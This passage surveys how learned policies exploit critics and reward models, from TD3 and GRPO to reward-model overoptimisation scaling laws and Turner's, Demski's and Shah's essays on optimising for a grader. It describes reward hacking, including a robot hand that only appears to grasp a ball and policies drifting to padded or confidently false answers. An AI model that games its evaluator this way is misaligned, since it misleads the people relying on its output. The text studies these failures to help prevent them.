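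Researchers already knew that methods that explicitly pick the highest-valued action tend to overestimate values. It was less obvious that this also happens with actors that make small gradient steps. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that it does for actors that output one definite action, such as a set of joint movements for a robot. The critic scores the action, and backpropagation runs from the score through the critic into the actor, as it runs from a discriminator into a generator.

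Their proof compares two imaginary updates of equal size. One follows the critic's gradient and leads to the action $a_c$, while the other follows the gradient of the true values and leads to $a_t$. With $\hat Q$ for the critic's estimate and averages over states left out,

$$\hat Q(a_c) \;\ge\; \hat Q(a_t) \;\ge\; Q(a_t) \;\ge\; Q(a_c)$$

The first inequality holds because, for small steps, the critic's own gradient is the direction that raises its estimate the most. The last holds for the same reason, with the true values in place of the critic's estimates. The middle one is an assumption that the critic doesn't underestimate the value of $a_t$ on average. Together, they imply that the critic overestimates the value of the action the actor moves to.

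A critic with one small error is enough to show the conflict. Let an action be any number $a$, with true value $-a^2$, and let the critic's estimate be $-a^2 + 0.4a$. The critic's errors average zero over actions from −1 to 1, and its estimate is exactly right at the best action, 0. But the actor climbs to 0.2, where the critic's estimate is 0.04 and the true value is −0.04. Compared with action 0, the actor's score is higher, the true reward is lower, and the critic's loss at the chosen action (half the squared error) has risen from zero to 0.0032. This is exploitation, and it involves conflict between the two components because the actor improves its score by moving to an action where the critic's loss is higher.

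If the critic then learns from the action 0.2 and lowers its estimate there, the actor's score drops. The correction only removes predicted reward that the actor was never going to receive, even if it looks like retaliation. The actor's next steps take it back towards the action that is actually best. Unlike a discriminator, a critic is no worse off when the other component improves, once it has caught up with the change.

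The correction may come too late, because the critic uses its own predictions as targets. If an overestimate of 0.08 enters at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the accumulated bias approaches 8. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop, in which a poor critic gives a bad action a high value and the actor adopts that action, which inflates the critic's next target.

They measured the effect in DDPG, then a leading method of this kind, on two simulated walking robots. They compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the rewards that followed in 1,000 test episodes, and found clear overestimation on both robots. In a separate experiment, they varied how fast the target network updated. With a fixed policy, the critic's values settled to similar levels at every speed. When the actor was learning from the critic at the same time, fast updates made the values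 diverge. The divergence came from the interaction between actor and critic, unlike the problem in the two-state example.

Their remedy, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two predictions in the target for both:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s') + \varepsilon\big)$$

Both critics have to overrate an action before the error can spread. The small random number $\varepsilon$ smooths the target so that the actor can't exploit a narrow spike in one critic's estimates. TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, a cruder version of the rule that the critic should learn faster. The scores below are total rewards at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

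| Simulated robot | TD3 | Without the two-critic minimum | Without the delayed actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,591 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 2,407 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 4,696 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 3,754 |

The two-critic minimum made a large difference on three of the four robots and almost none on HalfCheetah, so exploitation does more harm on some robots than on others. The delay helped on two robots and hardly mattered on the others.

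Taking the minimum replaces overestimation with underestimation. If two critics have independent standard normal errors, the lower of their estimates for an action worth zero averages about −0.56. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted this because an actor avoids underrated actions, so underestimates don't spread as overestimates do. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) builds on TD3 and concentrates on the problem of underestimation, which can keep an actor from trying actions that are better than the critics predict.

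### An actor that anticipates its critic

Ordinary actor-critic training updates each component as if the other were fixed. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) makes one component the leader, so that its update accounts for how the other will respond, using the same formula a firm could use to anticipate its rival's output.

In one example, the actor chooses a single number $\theta$ and receives the reward $-\theta^2/5$, so the best choice is zero. The critic estimates the reward as $w\theta$ and learns to match the actual reward at the actor's current $\theta$. Under ordinary updates, the parameters circle repeatedly before they reach the solution. As in the Dirac-GAN, nothing pushes the critic's slope $w$ toward zero when $\theta$ is zero, because the critic's loss there is zero for every $w$. This kind of circling can therefore occur even when the two losses aren't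 opposites, as they aren't here.

The example also shows that a critic can match the reward at the current action and still be wrong about how the reward changes when the action changes slightly. At $\theta = 0.5$ the reward is −0.05, and the critic matches it exactly with $w = -0.1$. An actor that follows the critic uses a slope of −0.1, but the true slope of the reward is −0.2. When the actor anticipates that the critic will readjust, the extra term in its gradient adds the missing −0.1, so the actor climbs the true reward and stops circling.

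In Zheng and colleagues' tests on simulated control tasks, versions with the actor as leader did at least as well as the ordinary ones, and often better. On a pole-balancing task, an anticipating actor with one critic update per step outperformed an ordinary actor with 80 updates. The advantage over soft actor-critic, which also rewards the actor for varying its actions, was smaller. The researchers suggest that this extra reward already makes the two components' training better behaved.

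They also tried making the critic the leader, which always gave worse results than making the actor the leader. They attribute this to the critic's squared-error loss, which makes its best response easier to compute than the actor's. Another reason may be that a critic trained to account for the actor's response can lower its own error by steering the actor towards actions whose rewards are easy to predict. Ordinary training never gives the critic a gradient through the actor's behaviour, so this remains only a potential conflict.

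### Language models with and without a critic

In reinforcement learning for language models, a critic may not be worth having. For years the standard actor-critic method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. The policy writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and after each token the critic predicts the final reward. The critic is often as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

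In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic, and later used it to train its reasoning model R1. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the correct answer scores about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. Without a critic, the policy has no critic errors to exploit. But every token in an answer gets the same credit, so mistakes in a correct answer are rewarded too, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails.

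Researchers at ByteDance argued in 2025 that PPO's poor results on long chains of reasoning came from badly trained critics. The critics usually started as copies of a reward model, which had been trained to score finished answers and gave misleading values to unfinished ones. PPO also passed the final reward back through the answer with a weight that shrank by 5% per token, so less than 1% of it remained after 100 tokens. The researchers' method, VC-PPO, trains the critic on the policy's answers before the policy starts to learn, and gives the critic the full final reward at every token.

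A successor, VAPO, scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, starting from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. From the same starting model, DeepSeek's run of GRPO had scored 47, and DAPO, a critic-free refinement of GRPO, had scored 50. Plain PPO scored only 5. VAPO includes several of DAPO's improvements and adds others, so its lead doesn't measure the value of a critic alone. A better test is to remove the critic's advance training, which lowered VAPO's score to 11. This drop would be expected if the policy depends on the critic's accuracy, and strange if the two were opponents.

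## What happens when a policy exploits its learned reward model?

When an actor exploits an error in its critic, the rewards that follow fall short of the critic's prediction, and the critic learns from the difference. This correction is missing when a reward model supplies the reward itself, as it often does for chatbots, because the environment doesn't score how helpful an answer is. If the reward model gives a bad answer a high score, training treats that score as the reward the answer earned. A critic trained alongside the policy would learn to predict the high score, so it wouldn't correct the reward model's mistake.

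### From comparisons to a reward

People often find it easier to compare two results than to score one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. For chatbots, raters compare two answers to the same prompt.

The reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$:

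$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two answers score 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 0.69. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the rater chose, so it is 0.37 if the rater chose the first and 1.17 if the rater chose the second. A gradient step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, and the gradient is more than twice as large if the rater chose the second. Adding 10 to every score would change none of the predictions, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

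The second stage trains the policy, which starts as a copy of a language model that can already follow instructions. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, give the standard objective for the policy to maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty for drifting from $\pi_0$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model would rarely give.

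If the starting model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ gives the first answer 73% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.11. With $\beta = 0.2$, it gives the first answer 99% of the time, at a divergence of 0.65. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model because raters have compared only a limited range of answers, and the reward model's scores outside that range are extrapolations.

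### Exploitation without a contest

Engineers usually train the reward model first, then freeze it while they train the policy. Across both stages, the system uses separate losses, but in the second stage only the policy's parameters change, and they are updated using one fixed loss.

Unlike a discriminator that is still learning, a frozen reward model gives a trick the same score however often the policy uses it. The trick doesn't raise the reward model's loss either, because that loss is computed on a fixed set of comparisons that the policy can't affect. The cross-effect of the policy's updates on the loss is therefore exactly zero. The reward model's predictions get worse only on the policy's new answers, which nobody is collecting judgements of.

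The policy's exploitation of its reward model is one-sided, much like the exploitation of the frozen discriminators in Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments. Simple tricks can raise a reward model's score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions longer answers, extra formatting and emojis.

### How far the true score falls

Researchers had often noticed that too much training against a reward model makes answers worse, but measuring the effect carefully would have taken a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs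 for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This changes no parameters but shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.4 for $n = 10$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.

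Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let the starting model's average gold score be zero. The gold scores followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it on new data with $n$ up to 60,000, where its predictions held. (The second formula can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite.)

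For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the gold score on the best-of-$n$ curve is 0.9 at $d = 1$ and 2.1 at $d = 3$, and it peaks at 2.5 at $d = 5$. It then falls to 2.1 at $d = 7$ and to zero at $d = 10$, where the answers are no better than the starting model's. Beyond that, they are worse. These round numbers exaggerate the distances, since reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-$n$ would take about 200 billion answers to a single prompt, and even 60,000 answers bring $d$ only to 3.2.

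A best-of-$n$ curve always returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, while the reinforcement-learning curve returns at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. For example, the reinforcement-learning curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ peaks at about $d = 4.5$ and reaches zero at $d = 12.2$. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so the KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

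Larger reward models were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, one value of $a$ fitted reward models of every size, while $b$ fell steadily as the models grew. For best-of-$n$, both constants changed smoothly and roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In the illustration, halving $b$ to 0.05 would move the peak from $d = 5$ to $d = 10$ and double its height to 5.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score over a single pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it much more.

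Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model noticeably faster. It started higher and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

The KL penalty, a standard part of the objective, made the policy settle closer to the starting model but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Stopping the training early would have had the same effect. This result could depend heavily on the training settings.

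### Why the curve turns down

One possible cause is noise in the scores. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true score plus an independent error, and the true score and error are both normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same variance. The average true score is then half the proxy score, so raising the proxy score from 2 to 4 raises the average true score from 1 to 2. With this kind of noise, high proxy scores overstate the true score, but further optimisation still improves it on average.

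Gao and colleagues attribute the decline itself mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy will have learned to reward length, and its scores will keep rising with length after the extra words have stopped helping. They link this error to the constant $b$, which would explain why $b$ falls as reward models get larger and generalise better.

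They also consider whether a policy might actively manipulate its reward model, and they expect that their curves might not hold for policies that could. But they don't think their models were capable of it, so the decline they measured doesn't require a policy with a strategy, let alone a hostile purpose.

### What later measurements added

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods adjust the policy on raters' comparisons without training a second network. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic fit, when GPT-4's judgements stand in for the gold score. So overoptimisation isn't always a conflict between two components, because these methods train only one. In both set-ups, training pushes the policy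 beyond what a limited set of comparisons covers.

How much a given number of comparisons can support is the subject of a recent revision of the scaling law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. The expected maximum of $m$ such draws grows only as $\sqrt{\log m}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and they carry no information about the rest, so the policy can't expect to beat the best of those $2M$. A KL divergence of $K$ sets a similar limit, since it allows the policy to pick roughly the best of $e^K$ answers. Whichever limit is lower applies, so the highest achievable gain grows as

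$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

up to a constant factor. This is a slow rate of growth. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The formula also suggests how far to let the policy drift. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the limit on the KL divergence by about 2.3, and a larger increase risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely and grew much more slowly than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern held when added noise changed a third of the labels. But the labels still came from a model, and the optimisation only selected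 or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written. They leave tests with human raters and actual policy training to future work.

A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the rise and fall of the true score remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), citing theoretical work from 2025, lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. It also points out that a proxy which overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. The size of a reward model's errors matters less than whether they favour the answers that optimisation moves towards.

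Some newer reward models write out a judgement before giving a score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), larger policies and larger judges were both associated with higher gold scores. The paper rightly does not claim a general law, since it fitted six coefficients to 16 configurations and used the same evaluator to select which versions of the policy to measure and to measure them.

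### Retraining on fresh judgements

The obvious remedy is to keep training the reward model while the policy learns. Christiano and colleagues did this from the start. Their policy produced behaviour, people compared clips of it, and the reward model learned from the comparisons, all at the same time. The robots learned most of their tasks from 700 human comparisons.

In one experiment with the video game Pong, training the reward model only on comparisons gathered at the beginning sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never scored any, so the same volley went on endlessly. The early clips came from a poor policy and didn't teach the reward model that an endless volley was a bad result. If people had compared clips of endless volleys with clips of winning shots, the reward model's score for volleying would have dropped.

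Retraining the reward model this way lowers the policy's score, just as updating a discriminator lowers a generator's. But the reward model's loss, like a critic's, depends only on how accurate its predictions are, so the pair is more like an actor and its critic than a GAN. People can use the policy's exploits to find where the reward model is wrong, and training against the corrected model produces a better policy. The new information is expensive because it comes from people.

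Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model during a run. Suppose engineers divide the run into $k$ equal parts and retrain the reward model on fresh labels before each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by $b\,d\log k$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, a policy that has moved to $d = 10$ scores about 0.8 with a frozen reward model and 6.3 with four parts. Each doubling of $k$ adds the same 2.8 points but requires twice as many extra rounds of labelling as the previous doubling. The formula must fail at some point, because it would let the score rise without limit. Retraining also doesn't reduce the shortfall caused by plain noise.

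### Retraining against a rule

In mathematics, a program can do some of the judging. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the known one. In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions the program accepted were correct, but it missed 204 of the 549 correct solutions, mostly because they presented the answer in an unexpected format. A reward model that reads the question, the known answer and the solution can handle more formats, but a policy can exploit it.

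Cooper combines the two. At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the policy is updated by GRPO. To update the reward model, Cooper then takes a solution that the rule marks as correct and has a second language model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer. After checking against the rule that the new answer is wrong, Cooper trains the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the original above the rewrite. The scores below are average accuracies on five sets of mathematics problems.

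| Source of the reward | Qwen policy (1.5 billion parameters) | Llama policy (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The paper gives 38.9 for the Qwen policy with a frozen reward model, but its five separate scores average 29.2.)

With the frozen reward model, the average reward jumped to nearly 1 during training while accuracy on real problems collapsed. With Cooper, the reward stayed at around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. Retraining therefore prevented this collapse, but Cooper beat the rule alone by only about half a point on each policy. An engineer who already has such a rule could get most of the benefit without any reward model.

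Cooper trains the policy and the reward model together, using the policy's correct solutions as the reward model's good examples. If the rule accepts none of the policy's solutions, Cooper skips the reward model's update. The bad examples are rewritten solutions, not the policy's own failures, so the reward model never trains directly on the tricks that raised the policy's score. Its accuracy on a separate test stayed near 89.7%. Hong and colleagues think the continual updates close loopholes before the policy can make much use of them. This seems plausible, but the steady accuracy means any improvement must be in places the test doesn't cover. The new information comes from the rule and the known answers, so the method works only where someone can supply both.

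### Retraining without outside labels

Two other methods retrain the reward model without new judgements from people or programs. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first train the policy on pairs of answers ranked by the current reward model. They then collect answers to new prompts from the policy before and after this training, and label the later version's answer as the better one. The reward model trains on these pairs, mixed with some of the earlier ones, and the policy then trains again with the updated reward model.

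Their policy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, its win rate, corrected for GPT-4's bias toward long answers, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated training with a frozen reward model reached only 47.2%, even though it used the whole dataset for the policy. The reward model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 84.7% to 87.0%, with nearly all of the gain on reasoning questions. The retrained reward model also produced a better policy when Shi and colleagues used it to train a different language model, so its improvement wasn't specific to the policy it was trained alongside.

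These results show that the labels were right often enough to be useful. But the labels are only reliable if a policy trained to score higher has become better, and in overoptimisation it has not. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, its later answers will be longer, and the labels will train the reward model to favour padding. The safeguards depend on the same reward model, which is used to choose which version of the policy to keep and which doubtful pairs to discard. The policy and reward model are so closely linked that neither can correct an error they share, and Shi and colleagues warn of overoptimisation if the rounds continue without limit.

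Huang, Xia and colleagues propose R2M, a method that feeds the reward model the hidden states of the policy's last layer along with the text. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes an answer. After each policy update, the reward model trains on the answers it scored highest and lowest for each prompt, treating the highest-scored one as better. Late in training, the answers become so alike that their scores hardly differ, so a second term in the loss widens the differences. Only a small part of the reward model changes, which keeps the amount of computation low.

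Retraining the reward model on its own rankings improved its accuracy on held-out preference comparisons, even though the method looks circular. The original reward model predicted 72.3% of them correctly. Adding the hidden states without training reduced this to 68.3% with one policy and 69.2% with another. After training, accuracy rose to 77.4% and 78.6%. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by about 3 points for a small Qwen policy and 6 for a larger Llama one. Replacing the hidden states with random noise removed the gain, so the states evidently carry information about quality that the reward model wasn't getting from the text.

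The average reward also rose, but this isn't good evidence of better answers, because the scorer is changing too and part of its loss pushes its scores toward extremes. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is more convincing because those labels come from neither the policy nor the scorer.

In R2M the policy supplies both the answers and some of the information used to score them, in the form of its hidden states. The reward model's loss doesn't depend on the policy doing badly, so the two work together again, although the policy can now also affect its score through those hidden states. The policy's update reinforces answers according to their scores but sends no gradient from the score back through the hidden states, which is in effect a stop-gradient. Without it, training would directly adjust the hidden states to raise the score.

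### An adversary for the reward model

None of these methods sets out to find a reward model's errors. Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, trains a separate policy to do only this. The adversary earns reward for answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ the second model's, the adversary maximises

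$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y)$$

with $\lambda$ usually above 1, and pays a large penalty if $r_1$ falls below the average for ordinary answers. The researchers add about 1,000 of its answers to the original comparisons, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and train the reward model again from scratch. After two rounds the adversary could no longer find answers that worked.

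The second reward model isn't always right, so the researchers checked the method against a gold model with 70 billion parameters. Disagreement between the two reward models was almost uncorrelated with the gold score for ordinary answers (−0.05), but strongly correlated with lower gold scores for the adversary's answers (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore informative only when it is extreme. The attack also worked on large reward models in use, including one with 340 billion parameters, which gave high scores to answers without punctuation or with random text in the middle.

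The adversary and the reward model have opposing objectives. The adversary is rewarded when its answers score highly, but those scores increase the reward model's loss when it retrains. Engineers discard the adversary afterwards. The policy they want to use could train against the improved reward model for three times as many steps before exploitation began. The engineers introduced a conflict between the adversary and the reward model to reduce this policy's exploitation of the reward model.

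### Policy against reward model, and both against people

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out a second source of overoptimisation, which is that human raters can prefer something they don't want. Their gold model's labels were correct by definition. In the best-known example, raters judged a simulated robot hand from video, and the hand learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A reward model that predicted those raters perfectly would have rewarded the same trick.

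The gap between the reward model's score and what people want therefore has two parts: the difference between the score and the raters' judgement, and the difference between that judgement and what people would want if they knew all the facts. In an invented example that shows each part separately, a policy can give one of three answers to a medical question.

| Answer | What people want | What raters prefer | Frozen reward model |
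|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but padded | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Confident and false | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With the frozen reward model, the policy learns to pad because the reward model overrates padding. If the engineers retrain the reward model on fresh judgements until it matches the raters exactly, the score for padding drops to 1 and the policy switches to the confident falsehood. The policy no longer exploits errors in the reward model, and it has its highest possible score. But people are worse off, since they now get a false answer instead of a tedious one.

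Agreement between the policy and the reward model is therefore a poor guide to whether the system does what people want. Cooper's rule compares solutions with known answers, so in its narrow field the labels are close to the truth and agreement is a good sign. In Mutual-Taught and R2M, the two components can reach agreement without human input, and only tests with outside labels can show whether the behavior they agree on is right. Adv-RM's adversaries improve the result for people as long as the second reward model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If both overrate confident falsehoods, an adversary gets little reward for producing them, and the error stays in the reward model, where the next policy can exploit it.

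## Can parts with separate losses still serve one purpose?

An engineer can easily make an evaluator agree with the component it evaluates by giving both the same loss, for example by training a critic on its actor's objective or a discriminator on its generator's. The system will then stop learning anything useful, which is the main reason engineers keep the losses separate.

### Why engineers separate the losses

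Suppose a delivery robot's critic keeps one number for each of two corridors, and the actor's score is the number for the corridor it takes. An engineer then gives the critic the actor's goal of raising that score. With a step size of 0.5, every trip adds 0.5 to the number for the corridor taken, whether or not the robot delivers its parcel. After ten trips along the left corridor and two along the right, the numbers have risen by 5 and 1, so the actor takes the left corridor even more often. These increases depend only on how many times the robot took each corridor, regardless of the reward it received there.

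A discriminator trained on the generator's non-saturating loss would learn to classify every generated image as real. The loss the two networks shared would fall towards zero while the images remained noise. The generator would also stop learning, because its gradient shrinks as the discriminator assigns its images a higher probability of being real. At a probability of 0.999, the gradient with respect to the discriminator's raw score is 500 times smaller than at 0.5.

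A score is informative only if worse work would have received a lower one. Separate losses keep scores informative by training the evaluator on something the other component doesn't control, such as the rewards that follow an action or human raters' choices. A stop-gradient can do the same within a single written loss. This protection is needed only when the evaluator learns. AlexNet didn't need it, because its loss compared each answer with a fixed label that no parameter could change.

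In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a human brain in which one signal trains every part, so that after any bad experience, backpropagation adjusts all the synapses to make that experience less likely. A man with this brain goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards, he is less keen on camping there, as the designer intended. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes make the bad signal rarer, but the last two do so by making him worse at noticing spiders.

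### Demski's two agents

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay he labels "slightly crazy", Demski considers what this separation means for agency. Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback about a whole strategy into improvements to its pieces. When a company's profits fall, for example, its managers have to work out whether to blame the product, the sales staff or the economy.

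In the 1970s John Holland began developing learning classifier systems, an early attempt to automate this. Many small rules exchanged a virtual currency, and a rule that produced a good output received some and passed part of it back to the rules that had activated it. The scheme was vulnerable to parasites, rules that accumulated currency by activating useful rules without contributing anything. Backpropagation avoids this problem by calculating how much each part affected the result.

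But backpropagation needs a function to differentiate. Demski argues that learning to predict automatically supplies one, because the outcome shows what the prediction should have been, but that learning to act does not. Someone who takes a job never finds out how the job they turned down would have gone, and may not know which of a hundred decisions led to a promotion. Demski conjectures that a system can learn to act only by getting its gradients from a part that has learned to predict, as an actor gets them from its critic. The acting part must then have no power over the predicting part, or it could improve its score by corrupting the predictions.

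Demski finds this unsatisfying. One part of the system works out how to maximise utility and the other how to maximise accuracy, which sounds to him like "two different consequentialist agents", that is, two agents that choose their actions to bring about different results. If the acting part ever escaped its overseer's control, it would destroy the structure that had made it an agent. Another problem is practical. A system with limited computing power should concentrate on predicting what matters to its goals, but this requires its goals to influence its predictions, which the protection is meant to prevent.

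Some systems learn without a separate predictor. Demski points out that evolution does, because reproductive success acts on each genome directly. An animal can't learn this way during its own life, since the feedback is its death. REINFORCE also learns to act without a critic. When a reader raised this, Demski first replied that REINFORCE depends on dividing experience into separate episodes, but he later accepted that a version without episodes was a plausible counterexample. GRPO has also succeeded with language models without a learned critic. A learned critic therefore seems to be very useful but not necessary. GRPO still needs a source of scores that the policy can't alter, so those scores need protection even when there is no critic.

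Byrnes questions whether the two parts need to share a goal. He would enjoy owning a copy of AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, and wouldn't mind that it does nothing for world peace. He also wouldn't retrain his own visual system to maximise the reward that guides his planning, because he wants to see what is really there. He thinks of an accurate subsystem as a tool, like a pocket calculator. This works only if the tool is limited. If AlphaZero could pursue goals with arbitrary power, Byrnes would want it to share his.

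Another reader objected that an ordinary predictor doesn't pursue accuracy. It follows a fixed procedure that happens to make it more accurate, and doesn't search for actions that would make its predictions come true. Demski agreed that he had dramatised the point, and redescribed the system as one agent built on machinery that isn't an agent.

The central bank's forecast of a bank run became extreme and false only when training took into account the full effect of publishing it. Such training rewards a forecaster for influencing the world to make its forecasts more accurate. Ordinary critics aren't trained this way, so an actor and its critic are better described as an agent with a tool than as two rival agents.

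### Optimising for a grader

So far, the evaluator has been part of the training process. An AI could also be made up of an actor and an evaluator, and make decisions by having the actor search for whatever the evaluator rates most highly. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, thinks this is a fundamentally bad design. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that an agent that cares only about how many diamonds an evaluator expects its plans to produce does not care about diamonds.

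Suppose engineers want diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and an actor whose only aim is to find the plan with the highest grade. Even if both work as designed, the actor will look for plans that the grader overrates, because a badly overrated plan gets a higher grade than an accurately graded one. A better actor will find more of the grader's errors. Combining a good actor with a good grader therefore doesn't make a system that is good at producing diamonds. Turner thinks that simpler goals, such as planting flowers, would have the same problem.

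The danger depends heavily on how many plans the actor considers. A grader might be almost exactly right about every plan except one in a million, to which it gives an enormous score. An actor that considers ten random plans then has a one in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan, while an actor that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it.

Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him want to do whatever she would judge to be hard work, or make him want to work hard. At first, she would see no difference. But as a boy who wants good judgements gets cleverer, he has a reason to find and exploit his mother's weaknesses. A boy who wants to work hard may sometimes be wrong about what that involves, but he has no reason to look for ways to be wrong.

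Turner's criticism doesn't apply to every use of a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't optimising for a grader, because they want the fun, not a high estimate of it. Turner also distinguishes using a grader to score plans from giving rewards in training. Rewards change a network's parameters, and a network rewarded for touching diamonds might come to want diamonds instead of rewards.

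This distinction offers less protection than it seems to. Gao and colleagues did not think their policies were capable of manipulating a reward model, yet the answers got worse as optimisation continued. The training procedure found the reward model's errors without any policy having to want a high score. The distinction matters after training stops, because the procedure then finds no more errors, whereas a policy that wants high grades will keep looking for them.

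Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, disputes Turner's argument. He says the grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit it, and that it could check the actor's reasoning as well as the finished plan. He also denies that such a system works against itself. If the actor's only aim is a high grade, a trick that earns one is a complete success by the actor's own standard, and only the people who wanted diamonds would see a failure. Shah adds that they would face much the same risk if they tried to make the AI want diamonds directly. If they once mistook a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewarded the AI for it, they might end up with an AI that wants pictures.

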